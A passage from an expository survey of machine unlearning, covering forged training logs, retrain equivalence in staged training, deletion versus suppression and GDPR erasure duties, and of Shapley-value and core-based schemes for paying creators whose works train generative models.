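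Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, they found substitutes that reproduced a training step with an error of about $10^{-6}$. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below $10^{-4}$. Because the learning rate was 0.01, the gradients differed by 100 times these errors. They tested a sample of steps rather than a complete forged log, and they did not test anything as large as a language model.

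The paper's general theorem is also narrower than its conclusion. The theorem assumes that the company can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data from the same source. Under those assumptions, almost any dataset is part of a larger one that can be forged using entirely different data. This shows that a log can't always settle the matter, but not that this particular company could forge its log.

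### What the forging argument defeats

Whether forging invalidates approximate unlearning depends on how unlearning is defined, although Thudi and colleagues conclude that it invalidates all existing approximate approaches. Suppose training with the former member's posts produces model X in 90% of runs and model Y in the other 10%, and training without them reverses these shares. An auditor who sees model X can't tell which data produced it. But a company that always returns its original model will return X 90% of the time, whereas retraining would produce it 10% of the time. The distributional definition in the previous section allows both datasets to produce X but limits how much the probabilities can differ, so the company fails it unless $\varepsilon$ is at least $\log 9$, about 2.2 (with $\delta = 0$).

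Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply, pointing out that the company could sample batches from the retained data in an unusual way so that X again appears in 90% of runs. However, the distributional definition compares the unlearned models with $A(D_R)$, where $A$ includes the company's ordinary sampling rule, so changing that rule changes the algorithm. If the ordinary algorithm produces the same distribution with and without a post, as it would for one of the duplicate documents discussed earlier, then leaving the model alone is correct unlearning.

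The argument therefore rules out any definition that counts a model as unlearned whenever some run on the retained data could have produced it. It also rules out proving deletion using only one final model or its log. Distributional definitions are unaffected, but someone has to check that the company followed the procedure the guarantee covers. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge this for certified removal, calling its guarantees rigorous but saying that the algorithm needs to be audited.

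They extend the argument to attribution and claim that nobody can blame a model's failure on particular data without further assumptions about training. In a counterfactual specification, the training process $T$ supplies those assumptions. A leave-one-out effect depends on what a fixed recipe would produce without an example, so it stays the same even if some other training history leads to the same parameters.

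Forging may also be harder to hide than the first experiments suggested. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) study the set of inputs whose gradients match that of a deleted example within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Under certain smoothness conditions, their bound on the volume of this set shrinks like $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the input hardly changes the gradient. If $d - r = 10$, a tolerance ten times tighter makes the bound 100,000 times smaller. They infer that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests on the batches could detect. They also cite work by Suliman and colleagues in which forged batches usually caused larger errors than ordinary randomness in training.

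However, a small set can consist of ordinary examples. A near copy of the deleted post has nearly the same gradient, and near copies are common in web text. The substitute batches Thudi and colleagues found contained only ordinary training examples. A tight tolerance on each step looks like a better defense than a search for odd data.

Thudi and colleagues recommend auditing the procedure. Cryptographic methods might let a company prove that it ran a particular computation on particular data, but the company could still run it on forged batches. An auditor would also need to know where the data came from and how the company chose the batches. Most users couldn't afford such a check, so Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator might do it for them.

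### Training in stages

Even an honest company may be unable to produce the model that retraining without the forgotten data would have given. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study models trained in stages, such as language models that get general training followed by instruction-following, mathematics or safety training. They focus on what they call local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, the data to be removed. This is attractive for large models because the compute it needs doesn't grow with the amount of retained data. These methods are also path-oblivious, meaning that they don't take the order of the training stages into account.

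The theory uses linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. A training stage on inputs $X$ and labels $y$ starts from the previous parameters $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ and returns

$$\arg\min_\theta \;\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2,$$

where $\mu > 0$ penalizes movement away from the starting point. One model, $\theta_{AB}$, learns dataset A and then dataset B. The other, $\theta_{BA}$, learns them in the opposite order, and both start from zero. Each then unlearns $k$ examples $(X_U, y_U)$ by gradient ascent, which raises the squared error on them. If $r_{t-1} = X_U\theta_{t-1} - y_U$ lists the model's errors on these examples before step $t$, the update is

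$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X_U^\top r_{t-1}.$$

Write this update for both models and subtract. The labels cancel, and the difference between the models, $\Delta\theta_t$, follows

$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M_U)^t\,\Delta\theta_0, \qquad M_U = \frac{2\eta}{k}\,X_U^\top X_U.$$

$M_U$ has positive eigenvalues in the directions that the forgotten inputs span and zero eigenvalues in all others. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the difference between the models by $1 + \lambda$ in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the models move apart in the spanned directions and the difference stays the same in the others. Gradient descent with small steps would instead multiply the difference by $I - M_U$, which would bring the models closer together in the spanned directions.

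Both effects appear in a model with two parameters. Let A be an example with input $(1, 0)$ and label 12, and B an example with input $(1, 1)$ and label 6. Set $\mu = 1$, and suppose the company has to unlearn A. Retraining on B alone gives the parameters $(2, 2)$. The table shows gradient ascent on A from both starting points, with $2\eta/k = 1$.

| Training order | Before unlearning | After one step | After two steps |
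|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (−12, 0) |
| B, then A | (7, 2) | (2, 2) | (−8, 2) |

The gap in the first parameter doubles at each step, from 1 to 2 to 4, while the gap in the second stays at 2.

When A came last, a single step of this size produces exactly the retrained model. In Yu and colleagues' setting, this always happens if the forget set is the whole last stage and $2\eta/k = 1/\mu$, because the ascent step then undoes that stage exactly. But the company has to know $\mu$ and that A came last. When A came first, the company needs more than the training history. The second parameter should rise from 0 to 2, but A's input is zero there, so A's gradient never moves it. Only B's data, or something saved from earlier training, could supply the correction.

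Yu and colleagues' theorem concerns the growing part of the gap. Let $d_t$ be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs after $t$ steps, and let $P_U$ project onto the directions spanned by the forgotten inputs. Once $t$ is large enough,

$$d_t \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_U^2\,\|P_U\Delta\theta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1 + \rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $\rho$ is an average of the positive eigenvalues of $M_U$, weighted by how much of the initial difference lies in each direction. $\sigma_U$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions. For data from continuous distributions and at least $k$ test inputs, the bound is positive with probability one. If both models were within $\epsilon$ of the same retrained model on this squared measure, they would be at most $4\epsilon$ apart, so eventually at least one of them must be more than $\epsilon$ from the retrained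 model.

The exponential growth is less damaging than it sounds, because gradient ascent on squared error has no natural stopping point and even a single model eventually diverges from its target, as both rows of the table show at the second step. The theorem also compares the models after equal numbers of steps and guarantees nothing about the first few steps. I think the error in the second parameter is the more serious obstacle, because stopping early doesn't avoid it.

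In the theorem, both models also have the same target, which is right when the forget set is a complete stage. If the former member's posts were scattered through a stage that also contained other data, each training order would have its own retrained model, and the two unlearned models wouldn't have to agree. But the gap between the two targets would stay fixed, so a long run of gradient ascent would still leave at least one model off its target.

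### Four training orders for the same language model

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in sequence. The datasets contained general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The researchers placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three datasets in a fixed order, so all four versions of a model have the same counterpart retrained without the refusals.

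They then unlearned the refusals with three local methods. Gradient ascent lowers the log probability of the refusals. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers it, but pushes less as the probability falls below its original level. SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original level. The table shows results after one pass through the refusals with gradient ascent. The first measure is the fall in the log probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings. The second is the percentage-point change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

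| Model | Measure | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Fall in refusals | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K change | −5.2 | −9.1 | −14.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama2-13B | Fall in refusals | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Llama2-13B | GSM8K change | +12.1 | +19.3 | +18.7 | +36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fall in refusals | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K change | +5.9 | −7.5 | −22.5 | +0.7 |

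The change in GSM8K accuracy differed by 24 points between training orders for Llama2-13B and by 28 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Yu and colleagues describe this as a difference of over 20% in how much accuracy the models lose. But higher scores are better in their results, so Llama2-13B apparently improved under every order, and the 20% is the spread between orders, not a loss. With NPO, the spreads for both models were about as large as these. With SimNPO, the spread was 26 points for Llama2-13B and 44 for Qwen2.5-14B.

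Models can change differently during unlearning and still end up in the same place. For example, one version could rise from 30% accuracy and another fall from 50%, and both could end at a retrained model's 40%. Better evidence that models end up in different places comes from pairs of Llama models that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning, on both the refusals and the retained prompts, and then diverged within a few steps. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how far any version was from a retrained model. They also lacked the resources to repeat runs of the largest models, so some of the spread may be noise. In four repeated runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the uncertainty was small for the first steps and grew as unlearning continued.

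In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals faded least when the model had learned them last. For Qwen2.5-14B with gradient ascent, they became more likely. In the two-parameter example, by contrast, data learned last was the easiest to remove, but only with one large step of exactly the right size. Unlearning in the language models used small steps, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the models had also learned the most recent data most thoroughly.

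Training order also affected whether models unlearned a response or just one wording of it. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two wordings of a compliant response to each of 40 unsafe requests, along with a refusal, in all six possible orders. They then applied unlearning to one of the compliant wordings. The other wording also became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first. All six models could have passed a test that used only the targeted wording.

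The results don't apply to methods that use retained data (such as datamodel matching), training designed for later deletion (such as SISA), or certified methods with more access to the model or data. The theorem covers only gradient ascent in linear regression, and the evidence for NPO and SimNPO is experimental. Within this scope, Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, ignoring the training history, and matching the retrained model. This gives the company a reason to keep records of its training stages and saved checkpoints.

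*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a related difference between unlearned and retrained language models. It gradually blends one model's parameters into the other's and tests the intermediate models. For most unlearning methods, measures of forgetting didn't change smoothly along this path, even when the two original models were about equally useful. The paper takes this as a sign that the two models work differently inside. But two independently retrained networks can also fail this test, so failing it is weaker evidence of failed unlearning than a difference in behavior.

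### Deleting influence and withholding content

The former member may care more about whether the model repeats what he wrote than whether it matches a retrained model, which is a separate goal. If other people's quotations of his posts stay in the training data, a correctly retrained model may still reproduce his words. If the company trains the model to refuse questions about him, the model may stop repeating his posts while they continue to affect its other answers.

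Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) measured the first effect in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*. They define the deletion floor as the expected loss on a record for a model retrained without it. In one experiment, they generated 90 families of similar records, deleted one record from a family and retrained a model that predicts a numerical property. When no relatives remained, the median loss on the deleted record was 0.326 times the original model's ordinary test error. The ratio was 0.041 with one relative left, about an eighth as much, and 0.020 with 15 left.

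This is because the retrained model's error on a deleted record is at most the sum of its error on a retained relative, the difference between its predictions for the two records, and the difference between their true labels. If all three are small, the model will predict the deleted record well without having seen it. The synthetic labels followed a smooth function, which makes this more likely. A quotation of a post is an even closer relative than these records were, but a language model may need to see the quotation several times before it can reproduce the text.

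Polat and colleagues also show how far a company can suppress content before it breaks a deletion guarantee. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and a retrained model's expected loss on a deleted record is 0.1. If the company wants the unlearned model to have an expected loss of 0.5 on it, then $(\varepsilon, 0)$-unlearning requires

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\log\frac{0.5}{0.1},\; \log\frac{1 - 0.1}{1 - 0.5}\right\} = \log 5 \approx 1.6.$$

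With $\varepsilon = 1.6$, the guarantee is weak because some outcomes can be five times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. If the company wants the model not to output information that a retrained model would know, the model's behavior cannot fully match the retrained model's.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" has come to cover both goals and should refer only to matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would call other methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal, depending on what each method does. The request "Forget Stephen King" doesn't specify a forget set. Someone has to decide whether it covers his biography, his novels or discussion of film adaptations, and that is a decision about what the model should be allowed to say.

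The distinction also matters for skills. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. Even if the model then refuses to answer the original questions, it may still be better at mathematics because of those solutions. If a model retrained without them would be worse at mathematics, unlearning has to remove the improvement too. A test that only checks whether the model can still answer the original questions would miss any improvement that remains.

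Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning benchmarks often do little more than check whether a model has stopped giving the right answers. TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, originally compared the unlearned model with a retrained one, but some later papers dropped the comparison and rewarded wrong or missing answers. A model that refuses every question scores very well on such a test, even though a retrained model would answer some of the questions correctly. According to their review, later studies have often found that models that passed such tests still retained the information.

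A common objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to obtain a reference. Retraining would take too much compute, and the company may no longer have the exact data or training recipe. Critics therefore prefer to define unlearning by something people can check, such as whether the model still reveals the content.

Yoon and colleagues reply that an objective can be hard to reach and still correctly describe what someone asked for. They suggest using the best available substitute and stating what it approximates, since they don't expect every researcher to retrain a frontier model. Researchers could repeat only the affected fine-tuning stage, run a smaller retraining study, or go back to a checkpoint from before the data was added. If no substitute is good enough, they can claim that the model withholds the content without calling this "unlearning".

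This reply works as an argument about terminology, but choosing a substitute is still difficult. In the two-parameter example, the checkpoint from before A is exactly the retrained model if A came last, but it is the untrained model $(0, 0)$ if A came first. Similarly, if a language model saw a post early in a long training run, a checkpoint from before the post lacks everything the model learned afterward. A smaller model isn't a reliable substitute either, because it may remember less of a post than a large one.

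The former member may well want both, but unlearning his own posts won't stop the model from learning about him through other people's posts. Yoon and colleagues also note that a retrained model may invent plausible answers where it lacks information. If he wants the model to decline questions about his address, the company will have to add a separate rule for that.

### What data-protection law asks of a trained model

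Papers on unlearning often cite the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a reason to match a retrained model. As adopted in 2016, Article 17 gives people the right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but it doesn't mention trained models or retraining. Velli (2024) notes that people can request erasure of data a company processed unlawfully, and that a regulator can order it without a request, but that erasure may be technically complex for an AI model.

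Whether the right reaches the model depends on whether the model itself counts as containing personal data. The Irish regulator put this, among other questions, to the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators, whose opinion addresses when and how a model can count as anonymous (EDPB, 2024). The French regulator, CNIL, reads the opinion as saying that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorize it. According to National Law Review's summary of CNIL's guidance, people can exercise their rights over both the training data and the model, unless the model is anonymous.

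According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, CNIL expects that honoring a request concerning a model will typically involve retraining, which a company can do periodically to handle many requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate, the company must instead apply robust filters or similar measures to the model's outputs. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions" and says that disproportionate cost and complexity can be taken into account. Filters leave the model's parameters unchanged, so CNIL's guidance can't always require a model to match a retrained one.

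A regulator can go further when a company broke the law by training on the data. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists retraining among the measures a regulator might order. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) instead treats the possibility of retraining as a factor in deciding whether deleting the whole dataset or the model would be proportionate. Both law firms see retraining as a possible remedy, but neither mentions a statistical test for whether an unlearned model matches a retrained one.

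The legal duty, as this guidance describes it, only partly matches the former member's counterfactual. It may require less, because his posts could have changed the model's output about music without leaving any personal data in the model. It may also require more, because the right covers data about him, whoever wrote it. If another member's post gives his address, a forget set containing only his own posts won't include it, so a model retrained without that set could still reveal where he lives.

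## Creator compensation: dividing credit among works and owners

A company may still owe a musician for her lyrics even if its model would be much the same without them. The effect of removing a work can be too small or too large to use as its share of revenue. If a melody and its lyrics are worth 10 together and nothing apart, removing either one reduces the value by 10, so the two effects add up to 20, although there is only 10 to divide.

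When works are substitutes, the effects of removing each one add up to less than the total. In the three-document example, where A and B are duplicates, the single removals account for only 4 of the 10. Scaling them up to 10 doesn't help, because C's owner would get all the money and the owners of A and B none. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, make the same objection to leave-one-out payments. They add that when there are very many sources, every removal effect can shrink to almost nothing.

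### The Shapley value

Economists treat this kind of division as a cooperative game. The game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the value $v(S)$ each group $S$ of players would produce, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Here the players can be works, owners or whole sources, and $v(S)$ can be any behavior measure for a model trained on the group's data. To divide $v(N)$, imagine the players joining one at a time, and credit each with the value added on arrival. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages this credit over all $n!$ orders of joining:

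$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the three documents there are six orders:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
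| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 |

A and B must get equal shares because they are duplicates. That C gets the same is an accident of these numbers.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole amount, $v(N)$. Symmetry means that two players who would add the same value to every group get the same share. The null-player axiom means that a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Linearity means that if the value is the sum of two parts, such as the revenue from two generated songs, each player's share is the sum of their shares of the parts. Leave-one-out effects satisfy all of these except efficiency.

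The axioms do not specify who the players are. Suppose A and B have one owner, who counts as a single player. If this owner joins first, they get 6 and C's owner gets 4. If C's owner joins first, the owner of A and B gets 8 and C's owner gets 2. The averages are 7 for the owner of A and B and 3 for C's owner. As separate players, A and B would get only 20/3 between them, so C's owner has lost 1/3 although no document has changed. The difference comes from the bonus of 2 for having C together with A or B, which goes to whichever player completes the combination. C receives it in two thirds of the orders when A and B join separately, but in only half when they join together.

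### Royalty shares for generated content

Wang and colleagues use the Shapley value to pay copyright owners each time a user generates something. Let $x$ be the generated song or image and $Q$ the prompt. They set

$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x \mid Q)}{p_\emptyset(x \mid Q)},$$

where $p_S$ is the probability (or probability density) of $x$ under a model that also trained on the data of the owners in $S$, and $p_\emptyset$ is the same quantity for a base model without any of their data. Owner $i$'s Shapley Royalty Share is $\phi_i / \sum_j \phi_j$, with zero in place of any negative value. The developer keeps part of the revenue and pays out the rest according to these shares.

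To test this, Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on a collection of art without Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso or Rembrandt, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four. For a painting in the style of one of them, that painter received the largest share. They also fine-tuned a small language model on combinations of five text collections. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest Shapley value, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative one. These results are reassuring, though the right answer was obvious in advance. They show that the shares tend to fall in a sensible order, but not whether their sizes are right, which also matters for payments.

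The ratio also pays out the owners' entire part of the revenue however little their works contributed, because the shares always add up to 1 if any value is positive. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the logos of four brands and asked it for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among them. The four brands received nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method avoids disproportionate payments, but the four brands would still divide the owners' entire part of the revenue for a logo to which they contributed almost nothing.

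Wang and colleagues concede that the efficiency axiom loses its meaning once the Shapley values become ratios. Linearity also fails. Suppose the first of two owners has a Shapley value of 9 for one song and 0.1 for another, while the second owner has 1 and 0.9. If each song brings in a dollar for the owners, split in proportion to their values, each owner gets a dollar in total, even though the first owner's values sum to 9.1 and the second's to 1.9.

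### Splitting and copying

How owners group their works can also change the result. Suppose two owners have two songs each, and any one of the four songs is enough to give the model a value of 6. With the owners as players, each gets 3. If one owner registers her two songs under separate companies, there are three interchangeable players. Each gets 2, so her two companies get 4 in total.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting raises an owner's expected total if all the data are random draws from one source and satisfy a condition on the learning curve. Let $g(s)$ be the expected gain in value from adding one more example to $s$ others. The condition is

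$$g(s) - g(s+1) > g(s+1) - g(s+2),$$

which holds, for instance, when each further example adds less than the one before and this decline gradually slows. Splitting does not always pay, however. The owner of A and B in the earlier example was better off as one player.

Lee and colleagues propose to compute the Shapley value of every single example and give each owner the sum:

$$\text{FGSV}(G) = \sum_{i \in G} \phi_i.$$

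Each of the four songs is worth 1.5, so each owner gets 3, however many companies they set up. Lee and colleagues add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other data are grouped. They prove that adding up the values of a group's members is the only rule that satisfies both this axiom and group versions of Shapley's four.

They compared the two rules on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. They then split Google's and Sprite's logos into sets of 20 and 10. Under the Shapley Royalty Share, both brands' total shares rose substantially and exceeded Vodafone's, even for images generated with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". The shares stayed stable when they summed example-level values instead. The definition guarantees this stability for exact values, so the experiment mainly tests whether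 the estimates are accurate enough to preserve it.

The choice of grouping also affects people who are not trying to cheat. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of dividing 442 diabetes patients by sex, age and body mass index. When they valued each group's data as a single unit, each of three age bands was the most valuable under at least one division, but when they added up the values of individual patients' data, the youngest band was always the most valuable.

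Owners can still profit by copying their works when work-level shares are summed. If the owner with two songs uploads a second copy of each, there are six interchangeable works worth 1 each, and she gets 4 of the 6. With owners as players, the copies would gain her nothing, because her collection would still count once. Switching from owner-level to work-level shares closes one loophole but opens another. It also changes honest owners' income, since somebody who wrote four interchangeable songs now gets twice as much as somebody who wrote two. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the scheme is meant to reward works or owners.

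Researchers knew about the copying problem well before generative models. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) calls Shapley fairness "inadequate for freely replicable goods" because, when two sellers each get half the credit, one can raise its share to two thirds by adding a copy of its data, leaving the other with one third. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version. If every player adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it, and a copy adds nothing once the original is present, then adding a copy never lowers a player's total Shapley value and can raise it.

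In their example, a player adds 3 when alone, 2 on average when joining one other player, and 1 when joining both others. The Shapley value weights these equally and gives the player 2. If the player adds one copy of itself, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, because the earlier of the two copies tends to arrive sooner than a single player would, and their combined credit rises to 7/3. As the player adds more copies, the combined credit approaches 3.

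C violates the assumption about larger groups because it adds more when A or B is present. So if C's owner added a copy, the total credit for C and its copy would be 3, down from 10/3 for C alone, because the first of the two to arrive would be more likely to come before both A and B and miss the bonus.

Other values resist copying but don't divide the total exactly. The Banzhaf value averages a player's contribution over all groups of other players, weighting each group equally. In Han and colleagues' example, it is 2 before and after one copy and drops to 1.5 after a second. For the three documents, it gives 3.5 each, the same as the linear datamodel's weights, for a sum of 10.5. Leave-one-out penalizes copying more, since the copier's credit falls to zero.

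That may deter an owner from duplicating her own songs, but it doesn't stop a pirate from uploading them under another name, which eliminates her credit. Lee and colleagues raise the same concern about people who only copy others' work, and they regard protection against both copying and splitting as an open problem. A different value function can remove the gain in some cases. In a test from *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), one party entered four extra copies of its handwritten digits. Its combined Shapley value rose when $v$ was the model's accuracy, but stayed equal to the honest party's under a function designed to prevent such gains.

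This affects the musician because fans have quoted her lyrics throughout the forum archive. If forty posts contain the same verse, any one of them is enough to provide the verse's full value of 6, and each counts as a separate player, then each post earns 0.15, which goes to the post's owner. To credit her for the full verse, the company would have to remove the duplicates or assign every copy to her before computing any shares.

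### Objections to the Shapley value as a standard of fairness

The axioms constrain how to divide $v$, but they don't determine what $v$ should be. Suppose the base model would produce a certain chorus with probability 0.05%. One owner's data raise this tenfold, to 0.5%. Another's raise it a hundredfold, to 5%, and both together raise it to 50%. If $v$ is the log probability, the shares are 33% and 67%. If $v$ is the increase in probability, they are about 45% and 55%. Each division satisfies all the axioms for its own value function.

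Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) faced a worse version of this problem in *AME*. They divide credit among training images, base models, fine-tuning work and prompts, and measure value by how similar the generated images are to a target image. Even an unrelated image has some similarity to the target, so contributors who added nothing useful received credit. Shi and colleagues therefore divide a contributor's weight in groups of up to two by 101 if the contributor's value alone is below a threshold they chose by comparison with human judgments. This may make the shares more plausible, but the result is no longer the Shapley value of the original game.

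Defenders of the Shapley value can correctly reply that every rule for dividing value needs some measure of value, and that disagreement about $v$ is disagreement about what the company is paying for. The axioms can therefore justify a payment only after the parties have agreed on the measure.

Critics may object to treating all orders of joining alike. Han and colleagues show that this gives every group size the same total weight, so what a musician would add to a model trained on nobody else's work counts as much as what she adds to a model trained on everybody else's. No company would train a model on her work alone, and for a language model, measuring what she adds in that case may make little sense. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that language models need a lot of data to produce anything meaningful, and they add uninformative examples to small training sets to reach a minimum size.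 Part of each payment then depends on the choice of those examples.

Giving more weight to large groups makes the calculation more realistic but brings back the problem with substitutes, because in a large group somebody else has usually supplied the same thing. With any change to the weights, the shares are also no longer guaranteed to add up to the total in every game. The reply is weaker if the real order of events matters morally. Suppose B is a later imitation of A. If only the three orders in which A precedes B count, A gets 20/3, B gets nothing and C still gets 10/3. People who think originators deserve more than imitators will prefer this division and reject symmetry, because symmetry depends only on what each document adds.

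Another objection is the amount of computation required. An exact calculation needs the value of all $2^n$ groups of $n$ sources, and each value may require training a model. The usual remedy is to sample random orders of the sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 orders, each of which yields one estimate of every source's contribution, and stores results to avoid training on the same group twice. For ten sources, this takes at most 578 training runs instead of 1,024. For thirty, it takes at most 1,858 instead of about a billion, although 64 orders may leave a lot of sampling error.

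Wang and colleagues reply that their scheme suits a few owners with large collections, and that a company can calculate shares for a sample of transactions and scale up the results. The company can also reuse the same trained models for every transaction in the sample. Neither reply helps much with millions of small owners. Even with Lee and colleagues' faster algorithm for example-level sums, the number of evaluations grows at least linearly with the number of examples. Wang and colleagues also mention In-Run Data Shapley, which estimates contributions during a single training run. It avoids retraining by changing the training process $T$ in the specification, so its scores may not match shares based on retraining.

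### Estimating group effects by unlearning

A company that wants only the effect of removing each owner's data needs one extra model per owner, but even that can be too expensive. *GUDA* replaces retraining with unlearning, briefly fine-tuning the full model to forget one group of training images. An image generator learns by removing noise from images. When it receives a noisy image from the forgotten group, the fine-tuning steers it toward retained images that could have produced a similar noisy image. Another term in the loss keeps its predictions on the retained images close to those of the original model.

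The score for a generated image $x$ and group $k$ is then

$$\text{GUDA}_k(x) = \text{ELBO}(x; \theta_{\text{full}}) - \text{ELBO}(x; \theta_{-k}),$$

where $\theta_{-k}$ is the unlearned model and the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a computable lower bound on the log probability of $x$. Once the company has the unlearned models, it can reuse them for any number of generated images.

The test on CIFAR-10 used 2,048 generated images and ten models, each retrained without one of the ten classes. The table shows how often each method identified the same most influential class as retraining, and how well their full class rankings agreed.

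| Method | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 |
| GUDA with another unlearning loss | 61.9% | 0.241 |
| DAS (gradient-based) | 71.6% | 0.267 |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 0.030 |

GUDA took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining and 35 for DAS. Its accuracy depends heavily on how well the unlearning works, since replacing only the loss that makes the model forget lowered accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, to below that of plain image similarity. Its lead over DAS is only about one point, so its clearer advantage is speed.

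For artistic styles, GUDA's top style matched that of the reference models for 45.6% of 320 images, compared with 33.8% for image similarity and about 6% for random guessing among the sixteen styles. The reference models were fine-tuned from the same Stable Diffusion checkpoint, some of them without the style in question, so comparing them doesn't measure what the model had already learned about that style in its original training.

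These results are more useful for finding a main contributor than for paying everybody. With a rank correlation of about 0.27, the order of the other groups is mostly unreliable, and the comparison doesn't test whether the scores are the right size. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) addresses the problem of paying on such noisy scores by making the form of each musician's contract depend on how accurately the platform can trace outputs to her catalog. Even perfect leave-group-out effects wouldn't be enough to divide revenue. To get Shapley values this way, the company would have to unlearn many combinations of groups, and *GUDA* tests only removing one group at a time.

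### What a group can withhold

Fair division concerns how to share what all the data produced together, whereas bargaining depends on what each side loses if the other walks away. For a group $G$ of owners, the company's loss is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus G).$$

This is the effect of removing the whole group, with its sign reversed. Removal effects divide revenue badly, but they are the right quantity for judging a threat to withdraw. The company loses nothing if only A's owner or only B's owner withdraws, but it loses 8 if both do. The musician's small removal effect may therefore explain why she has little bargaining power by herself, but it doesn't show that her work contributed little.

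The threat also has to concern data the company still needs permission to use. Refusing to license new songs affects the next model but not the current one. Once the company has copies of the old songs, the owners can withhold them only if a court or regulator prevents further use.

The Shapley value reflects some of this bargaining power if the developer is also a player. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the developer's share of revenue this way, with any group that excludes the developer worth nothing. If $n$ owners have interchangeable data and any one of them is enough, then in a random joining order the developer adds the full value unless it joins first, so its share is $n/(n+1)$. That is half with one owner and about 99% with a hundred. If the hundred owners formed a union that negotiated as a single player, the developer's share would fall to half.

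Another standard from game theory is the core, the set of divisions that give every group at least what it could produce by itself. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, apply it to creators whose work a model reads while answering a prompt. In this setting, removing a source only requires generating another answer, not training another model. They prefer the core to the Shapley value because it accounts for creators' incentives to break away, but they note that satisfying every group is rarely possible.

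The three documents show why. A and B could each produce 6 alone, which adds up to 12 when only 10 is available, so the core is empty. Harris and colleagues therefore use the least core, which minimizes the largest shortfall, $\varepsilon$, between what any group could produce alone and what it is paid. B must get at least $6 - \varepsilon$. A and C could produce all 10 without B, so they must get at least $10 - \varepsilon$ together, which leaves B at most $\varepsilon$. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that meets both conditions is 3, which gives A and B 3 each and C 4. C gets more than under the Shapley value because no other document can replace it. If one owner holds both A and B, the core is no longer empty, and it allows that owner anything from 6 to 8.

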